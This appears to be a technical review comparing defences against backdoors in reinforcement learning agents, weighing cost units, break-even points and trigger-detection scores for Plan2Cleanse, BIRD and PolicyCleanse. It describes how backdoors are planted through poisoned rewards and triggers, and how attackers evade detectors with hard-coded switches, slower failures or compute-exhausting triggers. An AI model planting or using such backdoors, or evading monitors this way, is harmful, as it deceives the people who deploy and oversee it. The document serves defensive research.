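# Comparing Backdoor Defences for Reinforcement Learning Agents: Interaction Budgets, Clean Data and Detection Scores

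## Backdoored agents, two kinds of defence, and what each one spends

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a video game, a simulated robot or a mobile phone network, and training strengthens behaviour that earns reward. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in the agent, usually during training. The agent performs normally until a particular input, called the trigger, appears, and then it acts badly.

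Training a good agent takes a lot of computing and tuning, so many users download a finished one or pay someone else to train it, and they can't easily tell what else it has learned. Researchers have proposed two broad kinds of defence. Some retrain the suspect agent before anyone uses it, and others leave it unchanged and filter, monitor or plan around it while it runs. The two kinds are hard to compare because they use resources at different times and measure them in different units. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) compares a planning defence with defences that retrain the agent, keeping sample usage "within the same order of magnitude" across methods. Whether that comparison is fair depends on what counts as a sample.

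### Agents and triggers

At each step $t$, the agent receives a state $s_t$ from the environment, picks an action $a_t$, and then receives a numerical reward $r_t$ and a new state. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, $\pi$. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights to raise the expected sum of rewards. An episode is one run from a reset to a natural end, such as the loss of the last life in a game. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode. Much of this research uses Atari games, where the return is the score.

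An Atari agent observes the screen, usually as a stack of the last few frames so that the network can tell which way objects are moving. In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) planted a backdoor triggered by a 3×3 patch of pixels in the top left corner of the screen. During training, they stamped the patch on a few frames and changed the reward to +1 if the agent's next move was the attacker's target action and −1 otherwise. Stamping 20,000 of 80 million training states was enough to make the trained agents choose the target action 99% to 100% of the time when the patch was present.

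The patch made the backdoored agents play much worse. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, a normal agent with the patch on its screen lasted 723 states on average before losing a life. Two agents with this kind of backdoor lasted 24 and 26. That is little more than the time between two hits of the ball, so they typically missed the next one or the one after. Without the patch, the same two agents lasted 660 and 621 states, against 613 for the normal agent, so someone who tested them only on ordinary games would have found nothing wrong.

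Outside a game, an attacker often can't paint pixels into an agent's input, but may control something the agent can see, such as another car or an opposing player. *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) uses this approach in contests between two simulated robots. In one contest, Run to Goal, the robots face each other and each tries to reach its own finish line first. The trigger is a sequence of movements by the opponent. In the paper's main example, the opponent stands still for a while.

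To build the backdoor, Wang and colleagues trained one policy to lose as fast as possible and took another that played to win. They then trained a single network with a short-term memory to imitate the winner until the trigger appeared and the loser afterwards. In races between four-legged "ant" robots, the resulting agent won 49.9% of the time against normal opponents and 23.8% when the opponent showed the trigger. It won 40.9% of races when the trigger lasted 5 steps and 5.0% when it lasted 100.

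*BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) calls the patch an instant trigger and the opponent's movements a sequential trigger. A defender has more possibilities to search when looking for a sequential trigger, because the number of possible movement sequences multiplies with every extra step, while a small patch can appear in only a limited number of places on a screen.

### Paying once, or paying at every alarm

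In a fine-tuning defence, the defender gathers experience with the suspect agent, uses that experience to change the agent's weights, and then deploys the changed agent. All the extra work happens before deployment, so each decision afterwards still takes one run of the network.

Wang and colleagues tried the simplest version on their own backdoors. They generated 1,000 normal episodes and trained the victim on them for 200 epochs, or passes through the data. The winning rate against the trigger rose by 6.8 to 15.2 percentage points in three of four contests and fell by 4.9 points in the fourth. Another 500 epochs changed it by no more than about a point. They conjecture that normal episodes almost never contain the trigger, so the extra training reinforces the winning behaviour and barely changes the losing one. This is plausible, and it suggests why several later defences first try to recover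 the trigger and then fine-tune the agent against it. Searching for the trigger adds to the defender's work before deployment.

A test-time defence does not change the agent's weights. This suits a defender who can query an agent but cannot access its internals, or one who lacks the means to retrain a very large model. A filter cleans the observation before the agent receives it. A monitor checks the agent's output and can override it. For example, Yu and colleagues' system measures how far the action probabilities stray from averages recorded in clean runs, and can substitute a reference action when the drift persists. Either method can require little enough computation to run at every step.

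A planner is a test-time defence that needs much more computation. The one that Chen and colleagues built for opponents' movements first uses a quick geometric test to compare the opponent's latest move with a stored map of dangerous ones. If there is no match, the agent's own action goes ahead. Otherwise, the planner simulates a range of alternatives from the current state and executes the one with the best predicted return. It repeats the whole computation at each new match.

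The defender cannot know a test-time defence's total resource use in advance, because it depends on how long the agent runs and how often the alarm sounds. A false alarm uses as much as a real one. Test-time defences also require work before test time. Someone has to draw up the map of dangerous moves, and Yu and colleagues' monitor needs its clean runs.

### Why one decision can take hundreds of simulated steps

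The usual planning method in this literature is Monte Carlo tree search, which made its name in computer Go. The idea is to choose an action by trying out its consequences in simulation, many times over, and keeping a record. The record has the form of a tree, in which each node is a state and each branch an action. Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues (2021), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search*, a review of the method, divide each iteration into four phases:

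1. Selection. Starting from the current state, the algorithm walks down the tree. It favours branches that have done well so far, with some allowance for branches it has rarely tried.
2. Expansion. At the edge of the tree it adds a new state.
3. Rollout. From there it plays on, at random or by following some policy, until the episode ends or a set number of steps has passed, and adds up the reward.
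4. Backpropagation. It writes the result into every node along the path it took.

When the budget runs out, the algorithm returns the action with the best record. It can stop at any time and still give an answer, but a single rollout is weak evidence because bad luck or poor later play can follow a good action. More iterations make the averages more reliable. *Multi-primitive in-memory computing for Monte Carlo tree search* (2026), a paper on specialised hardware, gives 5,000 iterations per move as typical for Go.

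A search with $N$ rollouts of $H$ steps each needs about $N \times H$ simulator steps. Thirty rollouts of 20 steps therefore take 600 steps to choose one action, which the agent alone would choose with a single run of its network. Chen and colleagues' planner uses between 600 and 1,000 simulator steps for each replanned decision in Atari, which is modest by the standards of Go. Its rollouts follow the suspect agent's own policy, with some noise in the early moves, so nearly every simulator step also requires a run of the agent's network.

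All of this requires a simulator that the planner can repeatedly set to the present state. Atari researchers already have one, because the game runs in an emulator. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) noted that almost every success of planning in Atari had relied on the emulator as an exact model of the game. A defender with a real robot has to build a simulator first.

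### Five currencies

Published defences report their costs in at least five units.

| Currency | One unit | Who typically spends it |
|---|---|---|
| Environment step | One decision by the agent and the environment's response, in training, tuning or deployment | Fine-tuning defences; anyone collecting clean data |
| Simulator step | One step in a copy of the environment that the defender can reset to a chosen state | Planners |
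| Policy query | One call to the agent's policy, whether or not the environment advances | Every defence, in very different amounts |
| Gradient update | One adjustment of the network's weights | Fine-tuning defences |
| Wall-clock time | Seconds or milliseconds on stated hardware | Every defence |

There is no fixed ratio between environment steps and policy queries. To look for a patch in Atari, Chen and colleagues divide the frame into 49 cells, paint over each cell in turn and check whether the agent's action changes. Including the query on the untouched frame, this takes 50 policy queries for each environment step. The search uses few environment steps, but its queries would be expensive if the agent were a large model behind a paid interface.

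Similarly, the number of gradient updates doesn't track the number of environment steps. Wang and colleagues' fine-tuning used 1,000 episodes of interaction, but over 200 epochs the network processed the equivalent of 200,000 episodes. A planner makes no gradient updates, so a comparison based on them would show it using no resources.

Simulator steps and environment steps are nearly the same in an emulated game, but they differ for a physical robot, where each environment step takes real time and can break something.

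Every method takes wall-clock time, which varies with the hardware, but the two kinds of defence have different time limits. Fine-tuning can run overnight, whereas a planner has to choose each action before it is due. That limit can be strict. Świechowski and colleagues describe a general video game playing competition that allows 40 milliseconds per move. A planner that takes too long per decision may therefore be unusable, even if its total running time is small.

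### Frames, steps and recorded pairs

Even a single measure of interaction can be ambiguous, because one timestep may cover several frames. Atari games run at about 60 frames a second, and most researchers use frame skip, in which the agent picks an action and the emulator repeats it for the next few frames, commonly four or five. *Gotta Learn Fast* (2018), a benchmark built on Sonic the Hedgehog games, adopts a skip of four from Atari practice, so each timestep covers about a fifteenth of a second.

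Suppose two papers each report 10,000 steps in Breakout with a frame skip of four. If steps are decisions in one paper and frames in the other, the first agent made 10,000 decisions over 40,000 frames, while the second made 2,500 decisions over 10,000 frames, so the budgets differ by a factor of four. Machado and colleagues found that papers did not report frame skip consistently, and they recommended including the skipped frames when measuring training data. Counting decisions works just as well, as long as the paper states the skip.

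Frame skip also determines how much time the planner has for each decision. At a fifteenth of a second per decision, a search of 600 to 1,000 simulator steps has to run at 9,000 to 15,000 steps per second to keep up with live play.

Figures given in "state-action pairs" are harder to interpret. A pair records one state and the action taken in it. Collecting a new pair takes one environment step, but training on a stored pair takes none, and a network can train on the same pairs hundreds of times. A figure of 50,000 pairs could therefore mean 50,000 new steps, an old log that required no new steps, or a selection from a much larger collection. A bare pair also contains no reward, so an agent can learn from it to imitate the action but not whether the action was good. Chen and colleagues call one rival's 50,000 state-action pairs comparable to their own simulator steps. The two may be comparable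 in size, but that doesn't establish how many new steps the pairs required.

### What a defence can achieve

Kiourti and colleagues distinguish three tasks for a defender: detecting whether an agent has a backdoor, identifying the trigger, and mitigating the harm so that the agent performs well even when the trigger appears. A defence that succeeds at one task may fail at another. For example, Wang and colleagues' fine-tuning improved play against the trigger in most contests without revealing that a trigger existed or what it was.

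A defence can also find a trigger without making the agent safer. Kiourti and colleagues applied Neural Cleanse, an image-classification method that tries to reconstruct a trigger, to their Breakout agents. It recovered a pattern close to the true patch when the backdoor forced one target action, but failed when the backdoor produced random actions. Even where it worked, the agent remained as vulnerable as before, because reconstructing the trigger does not change the agent. Papers also use "finding a trigger" to mean anything from locating it to recovering its exact pattern, so their detection scores often measure different things.

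The two standard measures of mitigation are the agent's return with the trigger and its return without it. Here $R(\pi, \mathcal{E})$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in an environment $\mathcal{E}$ without triggers, and $\widetilde{\mathcal{E}}$ is the same environment with them. In Kiourti and colleagues' formulation, the attacker wants a policy $\widetilde{\pi}$ whose return $R(\widetilde{\pi}, \mathcal{E})$ is close to that of a normal policy $\pi^*$, while $R(\widetilde{\pi}, \widetilde{\mathcal{E}})$ is as far below that of $\pi^*$ as possible. A defender wants to raise the return with the trigger back to the normal level without lowering the return without it. Both measures are necessary because an agent that ignores its screen is unaffected by a trigger patch but can't play Breakout well. Wang and colleagues reported winning rates after fine-tuning only against the trigger,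 so their results don't show whether ordinary play suffered.

Kiourti and colleagues add the condition that the trigger should make little difference to a normal agent, so that $R(\pi^*, \widetilde{\mathcal{E}})$ stays close to $R(\pi^*, \mathcal{E})$. Otherwise the supposed trigger may just be an obstacle. For example, an opponent that stands still in Run to Goal could well be an obstacle, because it may block the agent's way.

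The return with the trigger also depends on how often the trigger appears. Kiourti and colleagues put it on nearly every frame when they tested performance. Chen and colleagues used a poisoning rate (the share of steps that show the trigger) of 25% in Pong and 20% in Breakout. An agent with the same weights and the same trigger patch can score quite differently in these two setups.

Outside Atari, researchers often replace the return with a more natural measure, such as the data rate in a phone network or the winning rate in a contest. The choice of measure can change whether a trigger appears to hurt or help the victim. When Wang and colleagues triggered the backdoor in Run to Goal with two-legged robots, the victim's wins fell from 47.1% of races to 9.9%, but its losses also fell, from 52.2% to 20.8%, because 69.3% of the races now ended in a tie.

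## Pong and Breakout: one-off fine-tuning against planning at each decision

*Plan2Cleanse* compares its planner with three other defences in the Atari games Pong and Breakout. Neural Cleanse, an image-classification method that Kiourti and colleagues had already tried on Breakout agents, is used here as a fine-tuning defence. *BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs a trigger in a clean environment, where the attacker can't place triggers, and then fine-tunes the agent once before deployment. Provable Defense doesn't change the agent's weights, but uses clean observations collected in advance to filter every frame that reaches the agent.

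The Plan2Cleanse team planted patch triggers in agents for both games. They ended each Pong episode at the first point and cut Breakout episodes off at 550 steps. They chose these settings and the poisoning rates, 25% in Pong and 20% in Breakout, to match an earlier evaluation. *SHINE* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) had proposed a fine-tuning defence that works from recordings of the agent's own games and needs no clean environment. The Plan2Cleanse team ran SHINE's official code and exchanged several emails with its first author, but they couldn't reproduce the published results and left the defence out. The comparison therefore has no fine-tuning defence designed, like the planner, to work without clean data.

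### How the planner picks a replacement action

At each step of a game, the planner works as follows.

1. It checks for signs of the trigger. In Atari, the check relies on the part of the screen where an earlier search located the patch. If the check finds nothing, the agent's own action goes ahead and the planner uses no simulator steps.
2. If the check finds something, the planner copies the current state of the game into a simulator and plays $N$ rollouts from it, each $H$ steps long. The first rollout follows the agent's own choices exactly, so the suspect action is always among the candidates. The others add random noise to the agent's choices in the early steps and then let the agent play on undisturbed.
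3. It scores each rollout by its discounted return,

$$R = \sum_{j=1}^{H} \gamma^{\,j-1} r_j ,$$

where $r_j$ is the reward at step $j$ of the rollout and $\gamma$, a number no greater than 1, gives later rewards less weight. For each opening action, the planner stores the highest return that any rollout achieved.

4. It plays the opening action with the highest stored return. At the next step the agent is in charge again, unless the check finds the trigger once more.

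Suppose the ball in Breakout is dropping to the left of the paddle and the patch makes the agent move right. Rollouts that start with a move right miss the ball and get no reward, while some that start with a move left hit it and break a brick, so the planner moves left. Choosing this move takes 600 simulator steps, and the planner uses another 600 on the next frame if the patch is still there.

A planner can use a backdoored agent to predict the future because the patch changes only what the agent perceives, not the game itself. Yuan and colleagues state this assumption explicitly for attacks of this type. A simulation that starts from the true state can leave the patch out, so the agent plays normally in it.

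The planner depends on rewards arriving soon. If the ball is too far away to break a brick within 20 steps, every candidate earns the same return and the search cannot rank them.

This planner scores each action by its highest return, whereas ordinary tree search averages the returns, so a single high-scoring rollout can determine which action it chooses. That score is unlikely to be due to luck in an emulator that always responds to the same moves in the same way. In a noisier environment, using the maximum would tend to favour risky actions.

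The paper leaves some gaps for anyone reimplementing the planner for Atari. The noise threshold for Atari is 1, but the paper's two versions of the algorithm treat this setting differently. Read literally, the short version adds no noise, which would leave the planner only one opening action to test if the agent always picks the same action in a given state. The full version adds noise for two steps. Both use Gaussian noise, which makes sense for the forces on a robot's joints, but an Atari agent picks from a short list of joystick moves, and the paper doesn't explain how the noise applies to those.

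### Scores with and without the trigger

The table gives mean scores and standard deviations.

| Defence | Kind | Pong with trigger | Pong without | Breakout with trigger | Breakout without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.033 ± 0.145 | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 16.25 ± 0.63 | 22.93 ± 0.18 |
| Neural Cleanse | Fine-tuning | −0.037 ± 0.037 | 0.867 ± 0.009 | 6.45 ± 0.28 | 8.22 ± 0.27 |
| BIRD | Fine-tuning | 0.960 ± 0.016 | 0.960 ± 0.016 | 19.90 ± 0.04 | 19.90 ± 0.04 |
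| Provable Defense | Test-time filter | 0.973 ± 0.009 | 0.973 ± 0.009 | 21.46 ± 0.22 | 21.46 ± 0.22 |
| Plan2Cleanse | Test-time planner | 0.950 ± 0.033 | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 20.50 ± 0.72 | 22.93 ± 0.18 |

A Pong episode ends at the first point, so each episode scores either +1 or −1, and an agent with a mean score of $m$ wins a share $(1+m)/2$ of the points. The undefended agent wins every point without the trigger and about 52% with it. With the trigger present, the planner raises that to 97.5%, BIRD to 98% and Provable Defense to almost 99%. The planner's standard deviation is larger than the gaps between the three defences, so the Pong results hardly distinguish them.

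The defences differ more on Breakout than on Pong. The trigger lowers the undefended agent's score by 6.68 points. Provable Defense recovers 78% of that loss, the planner 64% and BIRD 55%. Neural Cleanse makes the agent perform much worse than it does with no defence, with or without the trigger.

The planner has a clear advantage in games without the trigger, where its scores equal the undefended agent's. The team attributes this to the absence of replanning in those games, which left the original agent to play as usual. In Breakout without the trigger, BIRD scores 13% below the original agent and Provable Defense scores 6% below it.

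Those last two percentages are less reliable than they appear, because BIRD and Provable Defense each have exactly the same mean and standard deviation with the trigger as without it in both games. Even with a very good defence, two separate sets of games would normally differ slightly in mean and spread. The paper gives no reason for the match, so a reader has only one measurement for each of these defences in each game and can't tell which condition it belongs to. That measurement can't support both the planner's lead in ordinary play and its near-tie under attack.

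It is also unclear which trigger the Pong scores refer to. According to the appendix, the main results use a 3×3 patch, but a separate table of patch sizes lists the same undefended score (0.033 ± 0.145) and the same planner mean (0.950) for a 4×4 patch. The planner's deviation is smaller in that table, at 0.014. Against the 3×3 patch, the planner scored 0.993. If BIRD and Provable Defense faced the 3×3 patch, the planner should rank first among the defences in Pong instead of third.

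The planner did worse against larger patches, scoring 0.753 in Pong with a 5×5 patch, or about 88% of points won. Among 4×4 patches, its score ranged from 0.787 for a cross to 0.973 for an equals sign. These tests did not include the other defences, so they can't show whether BIRD or Provable Defense would also have scored lower.

### The break-even point

The paper reports that BIRD used a total of about 30,000 environment steps in Pong and 50,000 in Breakout, and that Provable Defense used a total of 12,000 clean steps. It gives no Atari budget for Neural Cleanse. The planner uses 1,000 simulator steps per replanned decision in Pong (50 rollouts of 20 steps) and 600 in Breakout (30 rollouts of 20 steps). Whether it uses more steps in total than BIRD therefore depends on how often it replans.

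Let $F$ be the number of steps that a fine-tuning defence uses, $D$ the number that the planner uses beforehand to look for the trigger, and $c$ its cost per replanned decision. After $n$ replanned decisions, the planner has used $D + cn$ steps. It draws level with the fine-tuning defence when $D + cn = F$, so the break-even point is

$$n^* = \frac{F - D}{c} .$$

Planning has used fewer total steps than fine-tuning before this point and more after it. The formula adds simulator steps to environment steps, which is reasonable in Atari because both are steps of the same emulator.

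If $D$ is zero, the break-even point with BIRD is $30{,}000 / 1{,}000 = 30$ decisions in Pong and $50{,}000 / 600 \approx 83$ in Breakout. The paper doesn't give $D$ for the main comparison, but an appendix test of the patch search used 1,000 frames per agent. Subtracting 1,000 steps lowers the break-even points only to 29 and 82. The search looks larger when measured in policy queries. At 50 queries per frame, 1,000 frames take 50,000 queries, which equals the total number of environment steps BIRD uses in Breakout.

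A single game can contain more than 83 replanned decisions. A Breakout episode that lasts the full 550 steps, with the patch on 20% of them, has about 110 triggered steps. Replanning at each of these uses $110 \times 600 = 66{,}000$ simulator steps, more than BIRD's entire budget. If the triggers are spread evenly, the planner passes BIRD's total at about step 417. In Pong, with the patch on a quarter of the steps, it passes BIRD's total after only 120 steps of play.

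The real figure for an episode could be lower, because the agent may lose its last life before step 550 and the check may miss some triggered frames. The paper does not describe the exact check that the planner runs on each Atari frame or report how many decisions it replanned, so 66,000 is an estimate for a full episode based on the stated settings, not a measurement.

The number of rollouts per decision is also uncertain. In the main text, the planner runs 50 rollouts in Pong and 30 in Breakout. The hyperparameter table in the appendix swaps these numbers, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The next table shows the break-even points for both versions, again with $D$ ignored. It includes Provable Defense, which doesn't fine-tune the agent but also uses its 12,000 clean steps in advance.

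| Comparison | Rival's steps in advance | Break-even, main text | Break-even, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD, Pong | 30,000 | 30 decisions | 50 decisions |
| BIRD, Breakout | 50,000 | 83 decisions | 50 decisions |
| Provable Defense, Pong | 12,000 | 12 decisions | 20 decisions |
| Provable Defense, Breakout | 12,000 | 20 decisions | 12 decisions |

If the appendix is right, the full Breakout episode takes 110,000 simulator steps instead of 66,000. With either figure, the planner will have used more steps than each of the other two defences before the end of its first full episode under attack.

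### What "the same order of magnitude" covers

If budgets "of the same order of magnitude" are those where neither total is more than ten times the other, the team's claim is true in Breakout only from about 8 replanned decisions to about 833, on the main text's figures. At 110 decisions per episode, that range runs from the first tenth of the first episode to midway through the eighth. The planner uses less than a tenth of BIRD's budget before that range and more than ten times BIRD's budget after it. Over 100 full episodes, the planner would take 6.6 million simulator steps, or 132 times BIRD's budget.

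Atari evaluations normally average scores over many episodes to get a reliable result, so an evaluation could easily exceed the upper end. The paper reports 600 simulator steps per decision, but the scores in its results table summarise whole episodes. Readers could have checked the match directly if the paper had given the planner's total simulator steps over the games behind those scores.

BIRD's 50,000 steps may also understate what it normally uses. Plan2Cleanse reports matching its rivals' step counts to its own method's, which suggests that the number is a budget set for the comparison. Yu and colleagues timed several defences in four single-agent environments, using what they call each method's standard workflow. For BIRD, this meant 1,000 episodes of up to 2,000 steps before deployment, or at most 2 million steps. If BIRD needed that many in Breakout, the break-even point would rise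 to about 3,333 replanned decisions, or 30 full episodes under attack. The planner would then compare much better, though it would still use more steps than BIRD in a long deployment under steady attack.

A defender of the planner could argue that the two methods shouldn't be held to equal totals, because running all the steps up front and running them mostly under attack suit different deployments. Fine-tuning with BIRD takes all 50,000 steps even if no attacker ever appears. After its initial search, the planner needs no more simulator steps until the trigger shows up. If the trigger shows up on ten steps in the whole life of a Breakout agent, the planner uses 6,000 simulator steps, and on every other step the agent plays exactly as it did before. A user who can't change the agent's weights can't use BIRD, however many steps it takes.

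This is a good argument when attacks are rare. If the planner replans at a share $p$ of all steps, it reaches the break-even point after $n^*/p$ steps of play. In Breakout, that is about 417 steps when $p$ is 20%, but 83,000 steps, or about 150 full episodes, when $p$ is 0.1%. The Breakout experiments used 20%, and at that rate the planner can lose its advantage within one episode. The same reply is also a reason to test the planner at much lower rates.

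But the attacker chooses $p$. Someone who can keep the patch in view throughout a Breakout episode can force a search at all 550 steps, which would take 330,000 simulator steps. The attacker can therefore use the trigger to exhaust the defender's computing budget, even if every replacement action is good. A fine-tuned agent runs its network once per decision, however often the patch appears.

Fine-tuning has a greater advantage when an agent is deployed in many copies. A company can fine-tune one agent and install the new weights in a hundred places without using any more steps. The planner uses steps each time any copy replans, so it uses fewer than BIRD only for the first 83 decisions across all hundred copies, an average of less than one each.

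False alarms add to the planner's interaction count even when there is no attack. The planner's scores without the trigger in the published Atari results show no sign of false alarms. But if the check wrongly started a search on 1% of steps, it would cause 5 or 6 searches in a full Breakout episode. The planner would then reach BIRD's interaction total after about 15 episodes without an attack.

Plan2Cleanse describes two uses of its method that partly reflect this difference in timing. In an audit before deployment, the defender can run a large search for triggers from many starting states. As a safeguard during operation, the planner works with a limited budget from the current state. The audit is done once, much like fine-tuning, so a direct comparison of totals makes more sense for it than for the safeguard. The Atari mitigation scores come from the safeguard.

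### Delays that step counts miss

Step counts also leave out how long each decision takes. Plan2Cleanse reports timings for a simulated mobile phone network, where the agent assigns phones to base stations and sets transmission power. On a desktop computer with an Nvidia RTX 4070 Ti graphics card, one planning operation used about 50 simulator steps and took 26.1 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 6.9 milliseconds.

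The team compare this with the 10 milliseconds to 1 second that such networks allow for a near-real-time control loop, and conclude that the planner is well within the limit. That holds for most of the range, but a 10-millisecond loop would finish before the average search did.

The same 50 steps can also cause different delays, depending on how they are divided into rollouts. The main text describes 50 rollouts of one step each, while the hyperparameter table lists 10 rollouts of five steps. Separate rollouts can run in parallel on suitable hardware, but the steps within a rollout must run in sequence, so the second arrangement could take longer on such hardware.

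The paper gives step counts for Atari but no delays. Its network simulator ran fifty steps in 26.1 milliseconds, or about 1,900 steps per second. At that rate, a search would take about 0.3 seconds in Breakout and 0.5 seconds in Pong, while an agent with a frame skip of four has to act every fifteenth of a second. The true delays could be much shorter, because an Atari emulator may well run faster than the network simulator. The delays did not affect the published scores, since an emulator can pause until the planner finishes, but a moving robot or a live opponent would not.

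Once Provable Defense has its clean observations, it needs no more environment steps, but it must still filter each frame, which takes computing time that a step count leaves out. In the timing experiment by Yu and colleagues, it used only 10 episodes for preparation, against 1,000 for BIRD and 10,000 for SHINE. Each defence then ran for 1,000 more episodes. All three took hours. Yu and colleagues attribute Provable Defense's time to preparing the filter and to the filtering itself, which they consider slow enough to limit its use in a running agent. Their own monitor took 35 minutes, about 19 for calibration and 16 for play. They had an interest in their monitor doing well, but episode counts alone would have made Provable Defense look like the least demanding of the four.

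## Simulated robots and a wireless network: counting the search for a trigger

In the Run to Goal races, an ant robot's move consists of 8 numbers and a two-legged humanoid's of 17. A trigger of ten humanoid moves is a list of 170 continuous numbers, whereas the Atari search had only 49 cells to check. Chen and colleagues tested their method on such triggers in races with both kinds of robot and in their simulated phone network. They compared it there with *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022), a fine-tuning defence for two-player contests.

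Both methods start with a search, in which the defender controls the opponent in a simulator and tries sequences of moves to find one that makes the agent fail. PolicyCleanse then retrains the agent against the sequences it found, while Plan2Cleanse uses them to decide when to replan. The search is the term $D$ in the break-even formula, which was small in Atari but can be one of the largest terms here.

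### Training an opponent to find the trigger

Guo and colleagues noticed that a triggered agent keeps losing reward for many steps before it fails outright. They therefore train a second policy, a prober, whose goal is to make the suspect agent lose reward. The agent's own weights stay fixed during the search. Each training iteration has four parts:

1. The prober controls the opponent for $N$ steps, 40 for ants and 10 for humanoids. Its reward at each step is the agent's reward with the sign reversed.
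2. The opponent stands still for another 50 steps while the defender adds up the agent's rewards. This wait gives the backdoor time to show its effect.
3. The defender decides whether the moves were a trigger. A humanoid has to fall over. An ant has to lose an extreme amount of reward compared with 500 runs against a motionless opponent. The prober receives 1,000 points for a success and loses 1,000 for a failure.
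4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the prober's weights.

In symbols, the prober maximises

$$-\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t R_T^{(t)} + \gamma^N R_S^{(N)},$$

where $R_T^{(t)}$ is the agent's reward at step $t$ and $R_S^{(N)}$ is the bonus or penalty at the end. One iteration takes 90 steps with ants and 60 with humanoids.

A trigger that works from one starting position may fail from another. Each search therefore uses a single random seed, a number that fixes the simulator's random choices, and the defender trains a separate prober for each seed. Guo and colleagues define the trigger detection success rate (TDSR) as the share of seeds for which the defender finds a trigger at least once.

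The second stage, unlearning, starts from recordings of the agent failing. The defender replaces the agent's bad actions with ones that earn more reward, which takes further interaction with the environment. The agent then learns to imitate a mix of corrected and ordinary recordings. Guo and colleagues collected 10,000 ordinary episodes for ants and 100,000 for each of the other games.

Chen and colleagues list PolicyCleanse as needing no clean data. Guo and Huang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, describe it as assuming a clean environment, and Guo is also the first author of PolicyCleanse. The two descriptions are compatible if "clean data" means data that someone else has to supply. The defender generates the ordinary episodes by letting the agent play itself, but these episodes are clean only if no trigger can appear in the simulator.

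### Growing a tree of opponent moves

Plan2Cleanse replaces the prober with Monte Carlo tree search. Each branch of the tree is a move by the opponent, and the suspect agent responds as it normally would. The search is for the sequence of moves that gives the agent the lowest reward. Sequences can be up to 60 moves long for ants and up to 10 for humanoids and the phone network.

A tree can list every joystick move in Atari, but it can't list every setting of 17 continuous numbers. Chen and colleagues deal with this by dividing the space of moves into Voronoi cells. If the search has already tried the moves $a^{(1)}, \dots, a^{(n)}$ from some state, the cell of $a^{(i)}$ contains every move that is closer to it than to any other:

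$$\mathcal{V}(a^{(i)}) = \{a : \lVert a - a^{(i)} \rVert \le \lVert a - a^{(j)} \rVert \text{ for all } j \ne i\}.$$

Suppose each move consisted of two numbers, so that it was a point on a map. After three tries, the map has three cells, one for each move tried. With a fixed probability, the search picks its next point anywhere on the map. Otherwise, it picks one inside the cell of the move that has hurt the agent most so far. The new point splits that cell, so the search concentrates on smaller and smaller areas around harmful moves.

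The search replays promising sequences to check that they work. It then marks the states leading up to the failure, and the cells around the moves involved, as dangerous. The planner uses these cells as its map of dangerous moves during deployment.

Neither search needs the agent's weights, and PolicyCleanse needs them only for unlearning. Tree search, like the planner, needs a simulator that can return to earlier states, whereas a prober only has to restart from the same seed.

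Both searches also depend on near misses: if a sequence close to the true trigger makes the agent perform slightly worse, the search can move towards sequences that do more damage. Learned backdoors often respond to near misses. Guo and colleagues found that their recovered sequences could differ visibly from the planted trigger and still make the agent fail. Chen and colleagues found that recovered triggers were closer to planted triggers than ordinary sequences were in every environment. For humanoids, the average distance from the planted trigger was 2.5 for recovered triggers and 3.7 for ordinary sequences.

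An attacker can design a backdoor that has no near misses. Guo and Huang tested hard-coded backdoors, in which an "if" statement switches the agent to a separate failing policy. They measured how well PolicyCleanse separated triggered time steps from normal ones using AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. PolicyCleanse scored 0.617 for ants and 0.759 for humanoids with learned backdoors, but 0.502 for both with hard-coded ones. Tree search would also have no near misses to follow if the "if" statement responds only to an exact match. Guo and Huang considered Plan2Cleanse inapplicable to their setting and did not test it.

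Guo and colleagues tested an attacker who knows how the prober works. The attacker escaped detection in all four games by making the triggered agent fail more slowly. This change made the backdoor at least 19.6% less effective than the original, and the slower failure would give an operator watching the agent more time to step in.

### Success rates at 1,000 episodes

Chen and colleagues built 10 backdoored agents for each environment and allowed each search up to 1,000 episodes on each of 500 seeds. They sorted the phone-network agents by how often the trigger works: almost every time (high), fairly often (moderate) or rarely (minimal). The table gives the mean TDSR and its standard deviation.

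| Search | Ant | Humanoid | Network, high | Network, moderate | Network, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.586 ± 0.235 | 0.030 ± 0.021 | 0.013 ± 0.006 | 0.020 ± 0.006 | 0.015 ± 0.008 |
| PolicyCleanse | 0.595 ± 0.175 | 0.609 ± 0.083 | 0.949 ± 0.016 | 0.484 ± 0.208 | 0.121 ± 0.133 |
| Plan2Cleanse | 0.946 ± 0.032 | 0.997 ± 0.010 | 0.936 ± 0.027 | 0.906 ± 0.065 | 0.735 ± 0.178 |

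Plan2Cleanse leads in four of the five columns, and its lead is largest on the network agents whose triggers rarely work. PolicyCleanse is slightly ahead on the network agents whose triggers almost always work. Backdoored agents that never saw a trigger scored zero throughout, so spontaneous failures don't explain the results. The team also ran its full search on benign agents and found no triggers.

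The most surprising result is that in Ant, a trained prober did no better than an opponent moving at random. The gap of 0.009 is tiny next to standard deviations of around 0.2. Chen and colleagues suggest that ants have a narrower range of movement, so random moves sometimes hit the trigger by accident. They note that the original PolicyCleanse experiments had no such baseline. Without it, a TDSR of 0.595 looks like evidence that training a prober works. In Humanoid, where random moves succeed on only 3% of seeds, training clearly helps.

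Another possible explanation is that the test for ants is too easy to pass. Chen and colleagues accept a sequence as a trigger if the agent's loss exceeds

$$\text{median} + 4 \times 1.4826 \times \text{MAD},$$

where both statistics come from 500 random sequences and MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance from the median. If losses followed a bell curve, a random sequence would cross this line about once in 32,000 tries. A success rate of 58.6% over 1,000 episodes implies roughly one crossing in 1,100, assuming the same chance in each episode. Either random moves really do set off the backdoor or ants simply have more bad runs than a bell curve predicts.

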